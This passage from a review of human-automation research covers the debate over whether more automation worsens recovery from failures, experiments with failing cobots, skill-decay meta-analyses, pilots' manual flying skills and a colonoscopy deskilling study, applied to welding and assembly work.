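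The researchers then caused a disturbance, such as a leak, that made the plant use the relief system again. Later an automatic reactor shutdown did the same. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Some crews worked out the solution, some tried less useful approaches, and some never solved the problem.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

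Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal that this was not a proper test, mainly because it was the valve that had failed, not the automation. A procedure system that works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable one may help more. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the procedure system went down or recommended a wrong step.

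Wickens and colleagues also questioned the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers compared those ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The score might therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of what was happening in it.

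The reply raised three further problems. The experiment had only eight crews, so it might have missed a real effect on performance during failures. It did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation with the costs. The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They gave little weight to the operators' ratings, because people may rate new automation poorly if they dislike it or aren't used to it.

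The extra data make it less likely that the experiment missed a large effect on how crews dealt with the valve. But the main objection stands, because data collected while the procedure system was working can't show how crews would cope without it. Wickens and colleagues have the better case on awareness. The operators had dealt with the stuck valve repeatedly, so their ratings probably did draw on what had just happened, but nobody asked them about the state of the plant at a particular moment.

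Whether the automation failed depends partly on the definition of failure. The procedure system could not move to its next step while the valve was stuck, so from the crew's point of view it had stopped helping. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event, which present the meta-analysis as evidence, list a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of automation failure.

The definition matters for cobots too. A new batch of steel with a different edge is like the stuck valve, because the problem comes from outside the automation. A torch bent by a knock is a fault in the automation itself, which is the case Wickens and colleagues wanted tested. The nuclear experiment is mildly reassuring about the steel but irrelevant to the torch. Even for the steel, the reassurance is limited, because the procedure system guided crews through their work, and few cobots guide an operator through a diagnosis.

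The experiment is a good reason not to assume that more automation always makes recovery worse. But it can't show that expertise protects people when their own automation fails. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and regard the question as open, which seems right.

### The debate since 2020

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers had never defined automation failure well enough to agree on which failures make a fair test. They used three aviation safety events to illustrate how very narrow definitions leave out much of what goes wrong in real systems.

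The way experimenters schedule failures is a related problem. In a typical experiment, the automation fails at a fixed rate but at random moments, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. Failures at work usually have a context. A welder who knows that the clamps are old, or that the new supplier's steel tends to arrive bent, can look more carefully when a failure is more likely. Laboratory participants can't anticipate failures this way, so they may perform worse than experienced operators would.

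*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a small laboratory for studying more complicated failures, such as when automatic systems work against each other or automation does not detect its own limits. Operators take part one at a time, so the setup is closer to a cobot cell than a study of a control-room crew would be. In the bracket shop, a comparable failure would occur if a seam-tracking camera and an automatic fixture correction both shifted the weld to fix the same error.

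Recent research on other kinds of automation doesn't settle the question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of how partial automation affects drivers' workload, where they look, and what else they do. Earlier studies had disagreed about these effects. Drivers who look away more often may well be slower to take over, but that requires a separate test.

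*GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026), a commentary, calls it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to untrained people who use generative AI. It also says researchers have established the effect only in trained operators. This claim is hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis of experiments conducted mostly on students, unless a practice session before the experiment counts as training.

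### Lost awareness and lost skill

A person who takes over badly may have lost track of the situation or may no longer be able to do the job. Slides hosted by NASA list both among the reasons people fail to cope: they don't notice that something is wrong, don't understand what is wrong, or have lost skill after using automation for a long time. Gan and Gan identify a separate problem, that people may defer to the machine's judgement even when they know enough to correct it.

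Most takeover experiments last no more than a few hours. That is long enough for someone to lose track of what a machine is doing, but not for a welder to lose a skill that took years to build. Deskilling is therefore an unlikely explanation when participants in these experiments take over badly.

Experiments with novices are also hard to interpret because a student who learned the task that morning has little skill to lose and may still be learning. Participants who work by hand throughout the session get more practice than those who watch the automation. By the time the automation fails, the groups may differ in how well they have learned the task as well as in how closely they have followed the situation. Researchers can reduce this problem by training everyone until they stop improving, but they are then testing newly learned skill rather than the skill of a welder who has worked beside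 a cobot for five years.

Researchers could separate lost awareness from lost skill by adding a second test after the surprise failure. In this test, people would get a full briefing, a stopped machine and as much time as they want. If people who had used more automation did worse only in the surprise test, the likely cause would be lost awareness. If they did worse in both, the cause would be lost skill.

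Takeover experiments may overestimate how hard it is to take over from a cobot once the operator has noticed the fault, because the operator can usually stop the cobot and find out what has changed. They are a better guide when the arm moves unexpectedly and the operator has no time to investigate. They probably underestimate the difficulty for welders whose skill has faded over several years, because the participants have not gone that long without practice.

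## Experiments with robots that fail

Most takeover experiments put people in front of a screen, but a cobot operator has the failing arm within reach and can see, hear and usually stop it. Several research groups have staged errors with real or virtual cobots. Most of their participants were students or apprentices, and the researchers mainly recorded whether people noticed an error or how they felt about the robot afterwards. They seldom measured whether participants could fix the error.

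### Checking boards after a robot

An operator who inspects parts after a robot may be the last person who can catch what it missed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested how well people do this. Students searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot arm called Panda had checked their boards first, and asked them to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

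Panda only appeared to inspect the boards. Participants watched the arm carry a webcam from board to board, and later heard it working behind a partition, but it had no software for analysing the pictures. The researchers had decided in advance which defects would have a red mark. Each of the four blocks contained 80 images and 24 defects. Every defect in the first three blocks was marked, but five in the last block were not.

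Participants checking after the robot found 3.30 of these five defects on average, missing about 34%, while those working alone found 4.23, missing about 15%.

The evidence for this difference is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give roughly 0.06. Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference and registered the study publicly, which is a reasonable defence of a one-tailed test, but the result comes from 42 people and five defects.

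The researchers did not find that people searched less when a robot had already checked the boards, which they had also expected. The computer blurred each image except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board each person uncovered and how long it took. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up by about the same amount, from 19 seconds per image to 11. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

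Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the square over the boards but took in less of what they saw. They cite an older study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the active flight mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If this explanation is right, a supervisor in the bracket shop couldn't tell by watching or timing an inspector whether they would catch a displaced seam. The supervisor would have to slip in a few bad brackets and count how many the inspector found.

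The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The statistical tests of search time and area left out the last block, the one with the unmarked defects, and the sample was too small to detect any but large differences between the groups. People checking after the robot may also have been less practised at searching rather than less attentive. By the start of the last block, they had not needed to find any defects themselves, while people working alone had found dozens.

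In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects, so a person who left those marks in place and found 3.3 more would finish with about 22. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment, or roughly 19 in every 24. A reliable robot followed by a less attentive checker can therefore still catch more defects than a careful person working alone, although the second check adds less protection than the factory might have expected.

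Participants only had to mark defects. They didn't have to find out why the robot had missed one or stop it from happening again, so the experiment measured whether they noticed failures, not whether they could recover from them. It also can't show how experienced inspectors would do. The researchers excluded one participant because he regularly worked with electronic parts.

### Loafing or complacency

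Cymek and colleagues were looking for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. Studies of human teams have found more of it when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a capable colleague has already done the same work. A double check closely matches these conditions. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people assigned to check chemical products after a nearly faultless human colleague checked them less and less often, and they missed more defects than people who worked alone.

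An earlier experiment on loafing with a robot had a different result. In *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), participants filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, once alone and once in a team with either a person or a robot. Each team put its bags into a shared box. The number of bags filled in six minutes did not differ between the conditions, nor did the number filled incorrectly. But participants reported the least effort when they worked with the robot.

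The people filling gift bags said they tried less, but they performed the same. The people checking circuit boards said they tried just as hard, but they performed worse. If loafing means reduced effort, neither experiment is convincing evidence of it.

The difference between the tasks may explain more than the label does. In the bag task, the robot seems to have added to the participant's work without duplicating it, so a participant who slowed down could not count on the robot having already done the job. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which gave them little reason to rely on it. Onnasch and Panayotidis compared effort and output during normal work and did not measure recovery from a robot failure.

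Loafing is also hard to tell apart from complacency. Someone who checks carelessly after a reliable robot may feel that a teammate has already done the checking, or may have learned that the robot's marks are nearly always right. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving all participants identical marks and telling half that the marks came from a robot and half that they came from inspection software. Cymek and colleagues propose that future work study software without a robot body.

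The answer would matter to a factory. Recording who passed each part makes each person's contribution visible, which might reduce loafing, but it would probably have less effect on someone who has concluded that the robot doesn't make mistakes.

### A second job while the cobot works

Operators may also miss a failure because they are busy with something else. In *May I Have Your Attention?!*, Eesee, Kostolani and colleagues (2024) asked 16 students and researchers to connect 24 wires to a hub that a cobot held and turned for them. Participants also had to press a pedal whenever a screen turned black. The screen was otherwise white in the easier version, while in the harder one it also changed between other colours, which they had to ignore.

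People tended to do slightly worse in the harder version, but none of the differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold. The p-values were 0.054 for reported mental load, 0.105 for completion time, 0.134 for wiring errors and 0.282 for missed black screens. Most participants made no wiring errors, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Eesee and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the results confirm a theory about tasks competing for limited attention, though in their discussion they more carefully describe trends. Even a significant result would not have shown that working with a cobot uses up attention, because every participant worked with the cobot and had a second task. The researchers would have needed some participants to wire the hub without the cobot, and some to wire it with no screen to watch.

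They did not stage a robot failure, so they measured neither fault detection nor recovery. A black screen that appears about four times a minute is also much easier to notice than a seam that starts to drift once a year, and the participants knew what they were waiting for.

In an interview, one participant who took unusually long over the wiring said they had concentrated too hard on not missing a black screen. An operator who packs finished brackets while the cobot welds the next one also has to choose how much attention to give each task. If the factory counts packed boxes every hour but inspects welds only once a week, the operator has a good reason to focus on packing.

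### Faulty keys and permission to change the program

Wolffgramm and colleagues planted an error in the cobot's work. Forty students assembled keyboards, first by hand and then with a cobot that could fetch the keyboard, scan its barcode, lay out the 40 keys in order and inspect the result. They had seven and a half minutes for each keyboard. One of the cobot's programs contained a command to collect three faulty keys, which the students were supposed to leave in their holders. The researchers judged a student complacent if he or she took at least one faulty key in two out of three such checks.

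All the students could pause the cobot, but they differed in what else they could change. The researchers tested the students' situation awareness three times during the session.

| What the operator could change | Passed all levels of situation awareness | Handled most faulty-key checks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Pause, speed and division of tasks | 5 of 13 | 4 of 11 |
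| All of these and the program | 8 of 12 | 8 of 11 |

Operators who could edit the program did best on both measures, but the groups were very small. If three of the eight who handled the faulty keys well had failed, their group would have looked much like the others.

Operators who could change the speed and the division of tasks did no better than those who could only pause, so having more control may not be enough to keep people involved. Wolffgramm and colleagues think the two groups failed for opposite reasons. Operators who could only pause worked with a slow cobot that otherwise made no mistakes, and they turned their attention to other things. Of the 13 who could change the speed, 12 turned it up, and many then had trouble keeping pace and paid little attention to what the cobot was giving them. The researchers did not vary or measure time pressure, so this explanation is untested.

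The pause was of little use. Outside the faulty-key checks, only three of the 15 operators who had no other control used it, once or twice each. Ten of the 15 said afterwards that being able only to pause was very limiting. Stopping a cobot is the easiest intervention to provide, but operators have little reason to stop it if they can't change anything while it is stopped.

The operators who could edit the program scored well, but some of them had deleted the command that collected the faulty keys, so the cobot gave them no more faulty keys to catch. The group's score is therefore a poor measure of attention. Deleting the command is still a better intervention than leaving bad keys in their holders every time, because it removes the cause, much as a bracket operator might correct the welding path instead of sorting out bad brackets for the rest of the week.

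This was a real correction of a robot error, but Wolffgramm and colleagues did not measure recovery itself. They did not time the repairs or report how many operators deleted the faulty command. An assistant was also available to help. Six of the 12 operators who had permission to edit the programs changed at least one. Six said they had deliberately left the programs alone because of the deadline.

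Editing also had drawbacks. This group took longer with the cobot than by hand on 38 of the 59 keyboards for which the researchers had data. Two operators who changed a program without help ended up with missing keys or an arm that stopped in unexpected places. Three others suggested sensible changes that the system could not carry out during the session.

Besides the skill and permission to make a correction, a worker therefore needs a robot that accepts it and behaves predictably afterwards. Wolffgramm and colleagues spent six months building and testing their workstations and still found them far from robust. They concluded that the more an operator can change, the more robust a workstation has to be, and they recommended starting with ready-made program modules before letting operators edit individual commands.

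In the bracket shop, the operator could at first be allowed to shift the whole program but not to edit single points. That would reduce the risk of a programming mistake, but not of a wrong diagnosis.

The experiment did not test whether manual skill lasts. Every student had assembled the same keyboards by hand shortly before working with the cobot, and nobody had to return to manual assembly after a failure.

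### How a cobot reports a failure

A worker who doesn't notice a fault may still deal with it if the cobot reports it clearly. Klein and colleagues tried two ways of reporting faults in their experiment with apprentices, most of whom did not use the repair instructions until a researcher pointed them out. With one method, a ring of lights on the cobot turned from green to red as soon as the fault occurred, and a window on the tablet announced the failure and moved on to the repair process after 15 seconds. With the other, the light stayed green until the participant pressed a button to report the failure.

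The researchers did not separate the two versions in their preliminary results, so it isn't clear whether the automatic window led people to the repair sooner. Although 85.7% of participants noticed the light, only 33.3% could correctly match its colours to their meanings. This was partly because the perforated panel between the participant and the cobot blocked the view. The button version may have added to the confusion, since its red light only confirmed what the participant had just reported.

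Participants liked the tablet much better. About 87% found it helpful or very helpful for fixing the fault, and one said they would not have known how to continue without it. Others pointed out that a touchscreen is awkward for people who wear gloves or work in a dusty hall.

These ratings are evidence that the instructions were useful, but not that the apprentices had repair skills. If anything, people who could not have continued without the tablet were relying on it for knowledge they lacked. That may be acceptable for a known fault such as a dropped nut, but it is less helpful for a fault that nobody foresaw, because nobody will have written instructions for it.

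Unplanned faults disrupted Klein and colleagues' experiment for 19 of the 35 participants. Sometimes the gripper opened by accident, and sometimes the tablet responded late or a researcher had to reset it. The researchers expect that this did not affect their results, but it may have, because an accidental opening of the gripper looks much like one of the two planned faults, and a slow tablet could change what people think of it. A factory that relies on a tablet for repairs also needs a plan for when the tablet fails.

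Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, tested more kinds of message with 80 engineering students. In one task, the student and the cobot took turns adding blocks to a wooden tower. In the other, they pulled strings to steer a ball along a projected path, with the student controlling one direction and the cobot the other. Some students got no messages and could rely only on what they saw of the task. Others got spoken cues, signals on a screen, or both. In the ball task, the researchers also tried projecting instructions and the cobot's intentions onto the workspace.

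The researchers made the cobot fail in three ways. It stopped with a fault, gave late, incomplete or contradictory information about its status, or made a safe but unexpected movement, such as pulling the ball the wrong way. Contradictory information matters in a cobot cell because an operator who believes a wrong message will look for the fault in the wrong place.

Students finished the tower fastest with no messages, perhaps because it was already obvious whose turn it was. They finished the ball task fastest with the projected instructions. According to Biton and colleagues, these effects were strongest after the cobot made a wrong movement.

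This comes close to measuring recovery, since people may have got back on track sooner when they could see what the cobot intended to do. But completion time covers the whole task, and the researchers did not report separately how long students took to notice an error or to correct it. They also published no averages or test results for completion time, so a factory could not estimate how much time projected instructions would save.

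### Trust after a failure

Biton and colleagues focused more on how students felt after a failure than on what they did about it. When the cobot stopped, students mainly lost confidence in its reliability. When it moved unexpectedly, they felt less safe, and their heart measurements showed the largest increase in stress. After a stop, their physical reaction outlasted the failure, which the researchers took as a sign that trust was slow to recover.

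Those heart measurements are hard to interpret. The projected instructions also increased bodily arousal, which Biton and colleagues attributed to productive engagement because students performed well and gave the projection good ratings. They interpreted an increase after a failure as stress. Both interpretations may be right, but a manager with only the heart data could not tell whether an operator was concentrating or alarmed.

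*Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) studied how 39 people reacted to a failing cobot in virtual reality. After the failure, participants trusted the cobot less and felt less autonomy, the sense of acting by their own choice. A more severe failure reduced trust further, but did not reduce autonomy further. Clear communication about the failure and the next steps partly restored both.

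Neither trust nor autonomy is a measure of skill or recovery. A worker can trust a cobot completely without knowing how to restart it, and a master welder who distrusts it may be the best person to correct its welds when they drift. Autonomy is indirectly connected to skill. Glawe and colleagues cite a survey of 530 blue-collar workers, who felt more autonomous beside cobots that helped only when needed than beside cobots that always or never helped. Such a cobot would also leave workers some of the task to do by hand, but a survey of feelings can't establish whether their skill lasts.

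Lower trust can even be useful. A worker who finds one bad seam and starts checking every bracket is behaving sensibly if the robot's welding torch is bent. A reassuring message does harm if it leads the worker to go back to checking one bracket in fifty before anyone has straightened the torch.

Effective intervention depends on whether workers' trust matches the robot's actual condition. Researchers could test this by repairing the fault for only half of the participants. Some participants would get a message that only reassured them, and others would get one stating what had been repaired and what still needed checking. The researchers would then count how many parts each person inspected and how many defective parts got through.

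## Measurements of skill after long use of automation

To measure skill loss that is too slow to appear in a short experiment, researchers have tested people before and after a long break from a task. They have also tested pilots and doctors who routinely let automation do part of their work. The work these people do uses several of the same kinds of skill as welding, assembly or machining with robots, though none of them did those jobs.

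### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and then took a test again. The researchers left out any study in which participants rehearsed the task in their heads during the break, because they counted that as practice. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

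$$d=\frac{M_{\text{after the break}}-M_{\text{end of training}}}{SD}$$

Here $M$ is the average score and $SD$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A $d$ of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a trainee with the new average score would have ranked below about 84% of trainees at the end of training.

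Almost nine in ten of the results came from laboratory studies, and many of the tasks were purely mental. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, therefore repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve a physical action. The table compares Arthur's results with Tatel's for tasks scored on accuracy, with the number of data points in brackets.

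| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical actions scored on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

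(Arthur's figure for the first week leaves out three results from the first day, which showed no loss.)

Neither column falls steadily. Arthur's participants seem to have lost more skill in a week than in two months, which can't be how forgetting works. This is probably because each row contains different experiments with different tasks, so the table isn't a forgetting curve. The rows for long breaks also contain little data.

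The two analyses differ most on short breaks. When Tatel removed the mental tasks, the loss in the first week almost disappeared. A welder returning from a week's holiday should be fine, but after six months or more, losses were at least one standard deviation in both analyses.

Tatel then added the research published since 1998. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal article that followed the dissertation, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice. Speed fell by 0.06, as did scores that combined speed and accuracy. People lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed, and 11 for the combined scores.

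Suppose, for example, that newly trained welders place their seams 0.8 mm from the joint line on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. Tatel's model predicts that accuracy falls by 1.18 standard deviations after a year, so the average error would grow to about 1.04 mm. Whether that matters depends on the bracket's tolerance.

These averages are a poor guide to any one person or task. The length of the break accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results between studies. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

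The monthly rate probably overstates how quickly accuracy declines in real work. Tatel found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly in real-world tasks than in laboratory ones. Occasional chances to perform the task during the break also slowed the decline, by 0.06 standard deviations a month.

The participants had also usually just learned the task. Arthur and colleagues point out that many experimenters ended the training after a single error-free attempt. A master welder has practised far beyond that, and extra practice generally slows forgetting. One study they cite found this effect for taking apart and reassembling a machine gun, which is about as close as the older research gets to factory assembly.

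### Which skills go first

Arthur and colleagues found a smaller loss for physical tasks (−0.75) than for cognitive tasks (−1.15), which involve perception, problem solving and decisions. Tatel's analysis excluded purely mental tasks, so it can't confirm this difference.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an older experiment with similar results. Researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and working out where the aircraft was.

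The evidence is less consistent on whether people lose skill at fixed sequences faster than at continuous tasks. Researchers call a task closed if it has a definite beginning and end, like a pre-flight check, and open if it requires continuous adjustment, like tracking a moving target. In a welding cell, restarting the cobot is a closed task, and guiding a torch along a joint is an open one.

Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss of skill for open tasks (1.04) than for closed ones (0.71). They had expected skill at open tasks to last better, partly because people repeat the same corrections many times while learning them. They suspected that the comparison was unfair, since 85 of the 120 results for open tasks involved cognitive work, compared with 24 of the 58 for closed tasks. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that this imbalance explains about a third of the difference.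 Open tasks were also scored on accuracy more often, which could explain about half of the difference, although the two explanations may overlap.

In Tatel's newer data, open and closed tasks lost accuracy at the same rate. On scores that combined speed and accuracy, performance declined less on open tasks, as Arthur's team had originally expected. Five out of six of those scores came from medical and dental tasks, so the result may apply more to surgeons than to welders.

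Rarely used emergency procedures are more worrying. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them. A person who learned in a one-day course how to restart a cobot and hasn't done it since is in a similar position.

Both meta-analyses found greater losses in accuracy than in speed, although Tatel's monthly rates for the two were too close to distinguish statistically. People can also trade one for the other, so someone who hurries after a long break may finish on time but make more mistakes. A welder in the bracket shop who keeps up the usual pace may still be making worse seams than before.

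### Airline pilots without their automation

People in retention studies stop doing a task altogether, but a cobot operator, like a pilot using an autopilot, stays near the work while a machine does it. Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots who use an autopilot keep their manual skills.

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, flew a route in a full flight simulator at NASA. They flew part of it on autopilot and part by hand, both with a flight director, which displays the control movements needed to stay on course, and from the basic instruments alone. All 16 said they had practised flying by hand on basic instruments extensively during their early training, but only two still did so even sometimes.

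The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well. When they flew the approach to the runway by hand, they strayed too far sideways once in 32 attempts and left the descent path twice. They missed 3 of 96 speed assignments and no altitude assignments. They had more trouble when they had to break off the landing and climb away, which happens fast, and missed 14 of 64 speed assignments. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were reasonably well preserved but had faded enough that more practice might be worthwhile.

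The pilots also had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally stores the route and steers the aircraft from point to point. They used radio beacons instead, which none of them had practised recently. All but one could still tune in a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet.

When the pilots flew the arrival by hand along a route stored in the computer, they missed 10 of 96 altitude assignments, with average errors of less than 1,000 feet. An error of more than 4,000 feet seems more likely to come from losing track of which altitude applied than from poor manual control.

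To test whether pilots would recognise instrument failures, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of them. They gave the pilots a false heading and a false altitude while other instruments stayed correct. In a third failure, they blocked the air-pressure sensors, so all the airspeed readings were wrong but agreed with one another. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with cognitive tasks, including recognising these failures, than with handling the aircraft.

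The navigation test is better evidence of lost skill than most takeover experiments, because the pilots knew they would have to work without the computer. The instrument failures came as a surprise, so a pilot who missed one may have lost awareness rather than skill. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots in either case, so the conclusion that the pilots had become worse depends on the pilots' own account that they had once been thoroughly trained.

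Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20.0% of the time. The figure fell to 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 6.9% when they had only the basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while they used automation.

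This fits Böhle's view that people can keep learning from a process that a machine controls, as long as they stay engaged with it. A pilot who checks the computer's calculations still has to think about navigation, unlike one who programs the route and forgets about it. But this is a correlation among 16 pilots, and some may have been less attentive people who would have navigated badly anyway.

### Fine control and recent practice

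Other studies of pilots have found poorer manual control. In a study summarised in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, even though they believed they were still highly skilled. If welders judge their own skill equally poorly, a factory can't rely on asking them whether they can still weld.

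Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Each flew an instrument approach by hand, without a flight director, while the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path. They compared captains with first officers, and short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and so get less practice at approaches.

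The long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and the type of route predicted precision better than any other factor the researchers examined. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience, experience on the particular aircraft, or time since flight school.

Casner and colleagues found manual control largely intact and no significant link with recent practice. Much of the difference between their results and Haslbeck and Hörmann's probably comes from what each team measured. Casner's team counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or completely off the scale of the course indicator. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without crossing any of these limits. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured the size of the deviation, so they could detect a decline in pilots who were still flying safely.

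Casner's study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of practice, because it had 16 pilots, all on the same type of aircraft, and only two of them ever practised on basic instruments alone. Together, the two studies suggest that experienced pilots who rarely fly by hand usually remain competent but lose some precision. The certification result doesn't contradict this, since a pilot can fall short of an examiner's standard and still be able to land.

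It is harder to say how much of the long-haul pilots' decline comes from automation, because they also make fewer approaches of any kind, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly. *Flying the Needles* is good evidence that lack of practice erodes fine control, but weaker evidence that automation in particular caused the decline.

### Doctors working without AI again

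The most discussed recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after AI assistance became routine at their clinics.

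The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. If nothing else had changed, that would mean they missed adenomas in 60 more patients per 1,000. Because these doctors already had the skill, the study concerns deskilling rather than never-skilling, the term *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses for when trainees never acquire a skill.

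Critics object that the study followed only 19 doctors, so a few of them could have strongly influenced the result. They also point out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. If the later patients had fewer, the detection rate would have fallen without any decline in the doctors' skill.

The study also didn't report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry this step find less. If the doctors in the study had begun to hurry, their detection rate might have fallen because of a heavier workload or a new habit, and they might recover it by slowing down.

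Two other outcomes, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Their conclusion may be too strong, since a small study can easily fail to detect a real decline, particularly in less common findings. But if the doctors had become much worse at spotting adenomas, they would probably have found noticeably fewer per examination.

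An earlier randomised trial had found that AI of this kind didn't improve detection. This makes dependence a less convincing explanation, because doctors should have little reason to rely on software that doesn't help. But both findings could be true if doctors look less carefully when the software is on. Its help and their reduced attention could then cancel out, and detection would drop once the software was gone. Neither study shows that this happened.

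The result justifies repeating the measurement with matched patients and recorded withdrawal times, but it isn't strong enough to establish that AI made the doctors worse. Margondai and colleagues (2026) count it as the only field study of its kind, alongside the research on pilots and some small or correlational findings.

Evidence on more familiar technologies is mixed. People who habitually use satellite navigation have worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years, but calculators improved students' mathematical skills in two meta-analyses of classroom studies. The calculator result suggests that not every tool erodes the skill it replaces. It is less reassuring about cobots, because students in a mathematics class are still learning and practising mathematics, while an operator may have no reason to weld by hand.

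### What carries over to welders and assemblers

An experienced welder probably keeps torch control longer than any other skill used in the bracket shop, because it is physical and continuous and the welder has practised it for years beyond basic competence. After a year beside a cobot, such a welder would probably still make usable brackets by hand but place the seams less precisely. This might go unnoticed on a bracket with a generous tolerance but cause rejects on one with a tight tolerance.

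Studies of pilots may overestimate how well welders keep their skills when they work with cobots. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots still turned off the autopilot at least sometimes to stay in practice, whereas a cobot may weld every seam for months. The results on recent practice also suggest that a shop shouldn't choose its backup welder by years of experience alone. A welder with ten years' experience who does hand repairs every week could well be more precise than one with thirty years' experience who hasn't welded for months.

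Manual assembly should follow a similar pattern, with workers remembering the movements longer than the order of the steps. A worker who has assembled the same gearbox thousands of times may remember both. A machinist would probably keep the feel for a hand-operated machine longer than the ability to work out settings for an unfamiliar metal. I extrapolated these predictions from other tasks, and a before-and-after test in either trade could prove them wrong.

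Knowledge of the robot is likely to fade sooner. An operator who redefines a tool centre point once a year has to remember a sequence of steps that they never practised enough to make a habit. Diagnosis is also cognitive work, and evidence from pilots suggests that it will suffer most in operators who have stopped thinking about what the cobot is doing.

An operator can usually stop the cobot and read the manual, so forgetting a procedure matters most when the operator can't tell that anything is wrong, or skips a safety step without realising there was one.

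The colonoscopy study is the nearest comparison for visual inspection. It raises the possibility that inspectors who rely on a camera to flag bad seams will find fewer of them when the camera is down. Given the objections to that study, a factory would do better to test its own inspectors with the camera switched off than to assume their detection rate has fallen by 6 percentage points or any other amount.

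The monthly rates from the retention studies apply best to workers who learned to weld on a short course after the cobot arrived, because they, like the studies' participants, learned the skill recently and have had little practice. If these workers then leave the welding to the cobot, they could lose half their gain in accuracy within about seven months.

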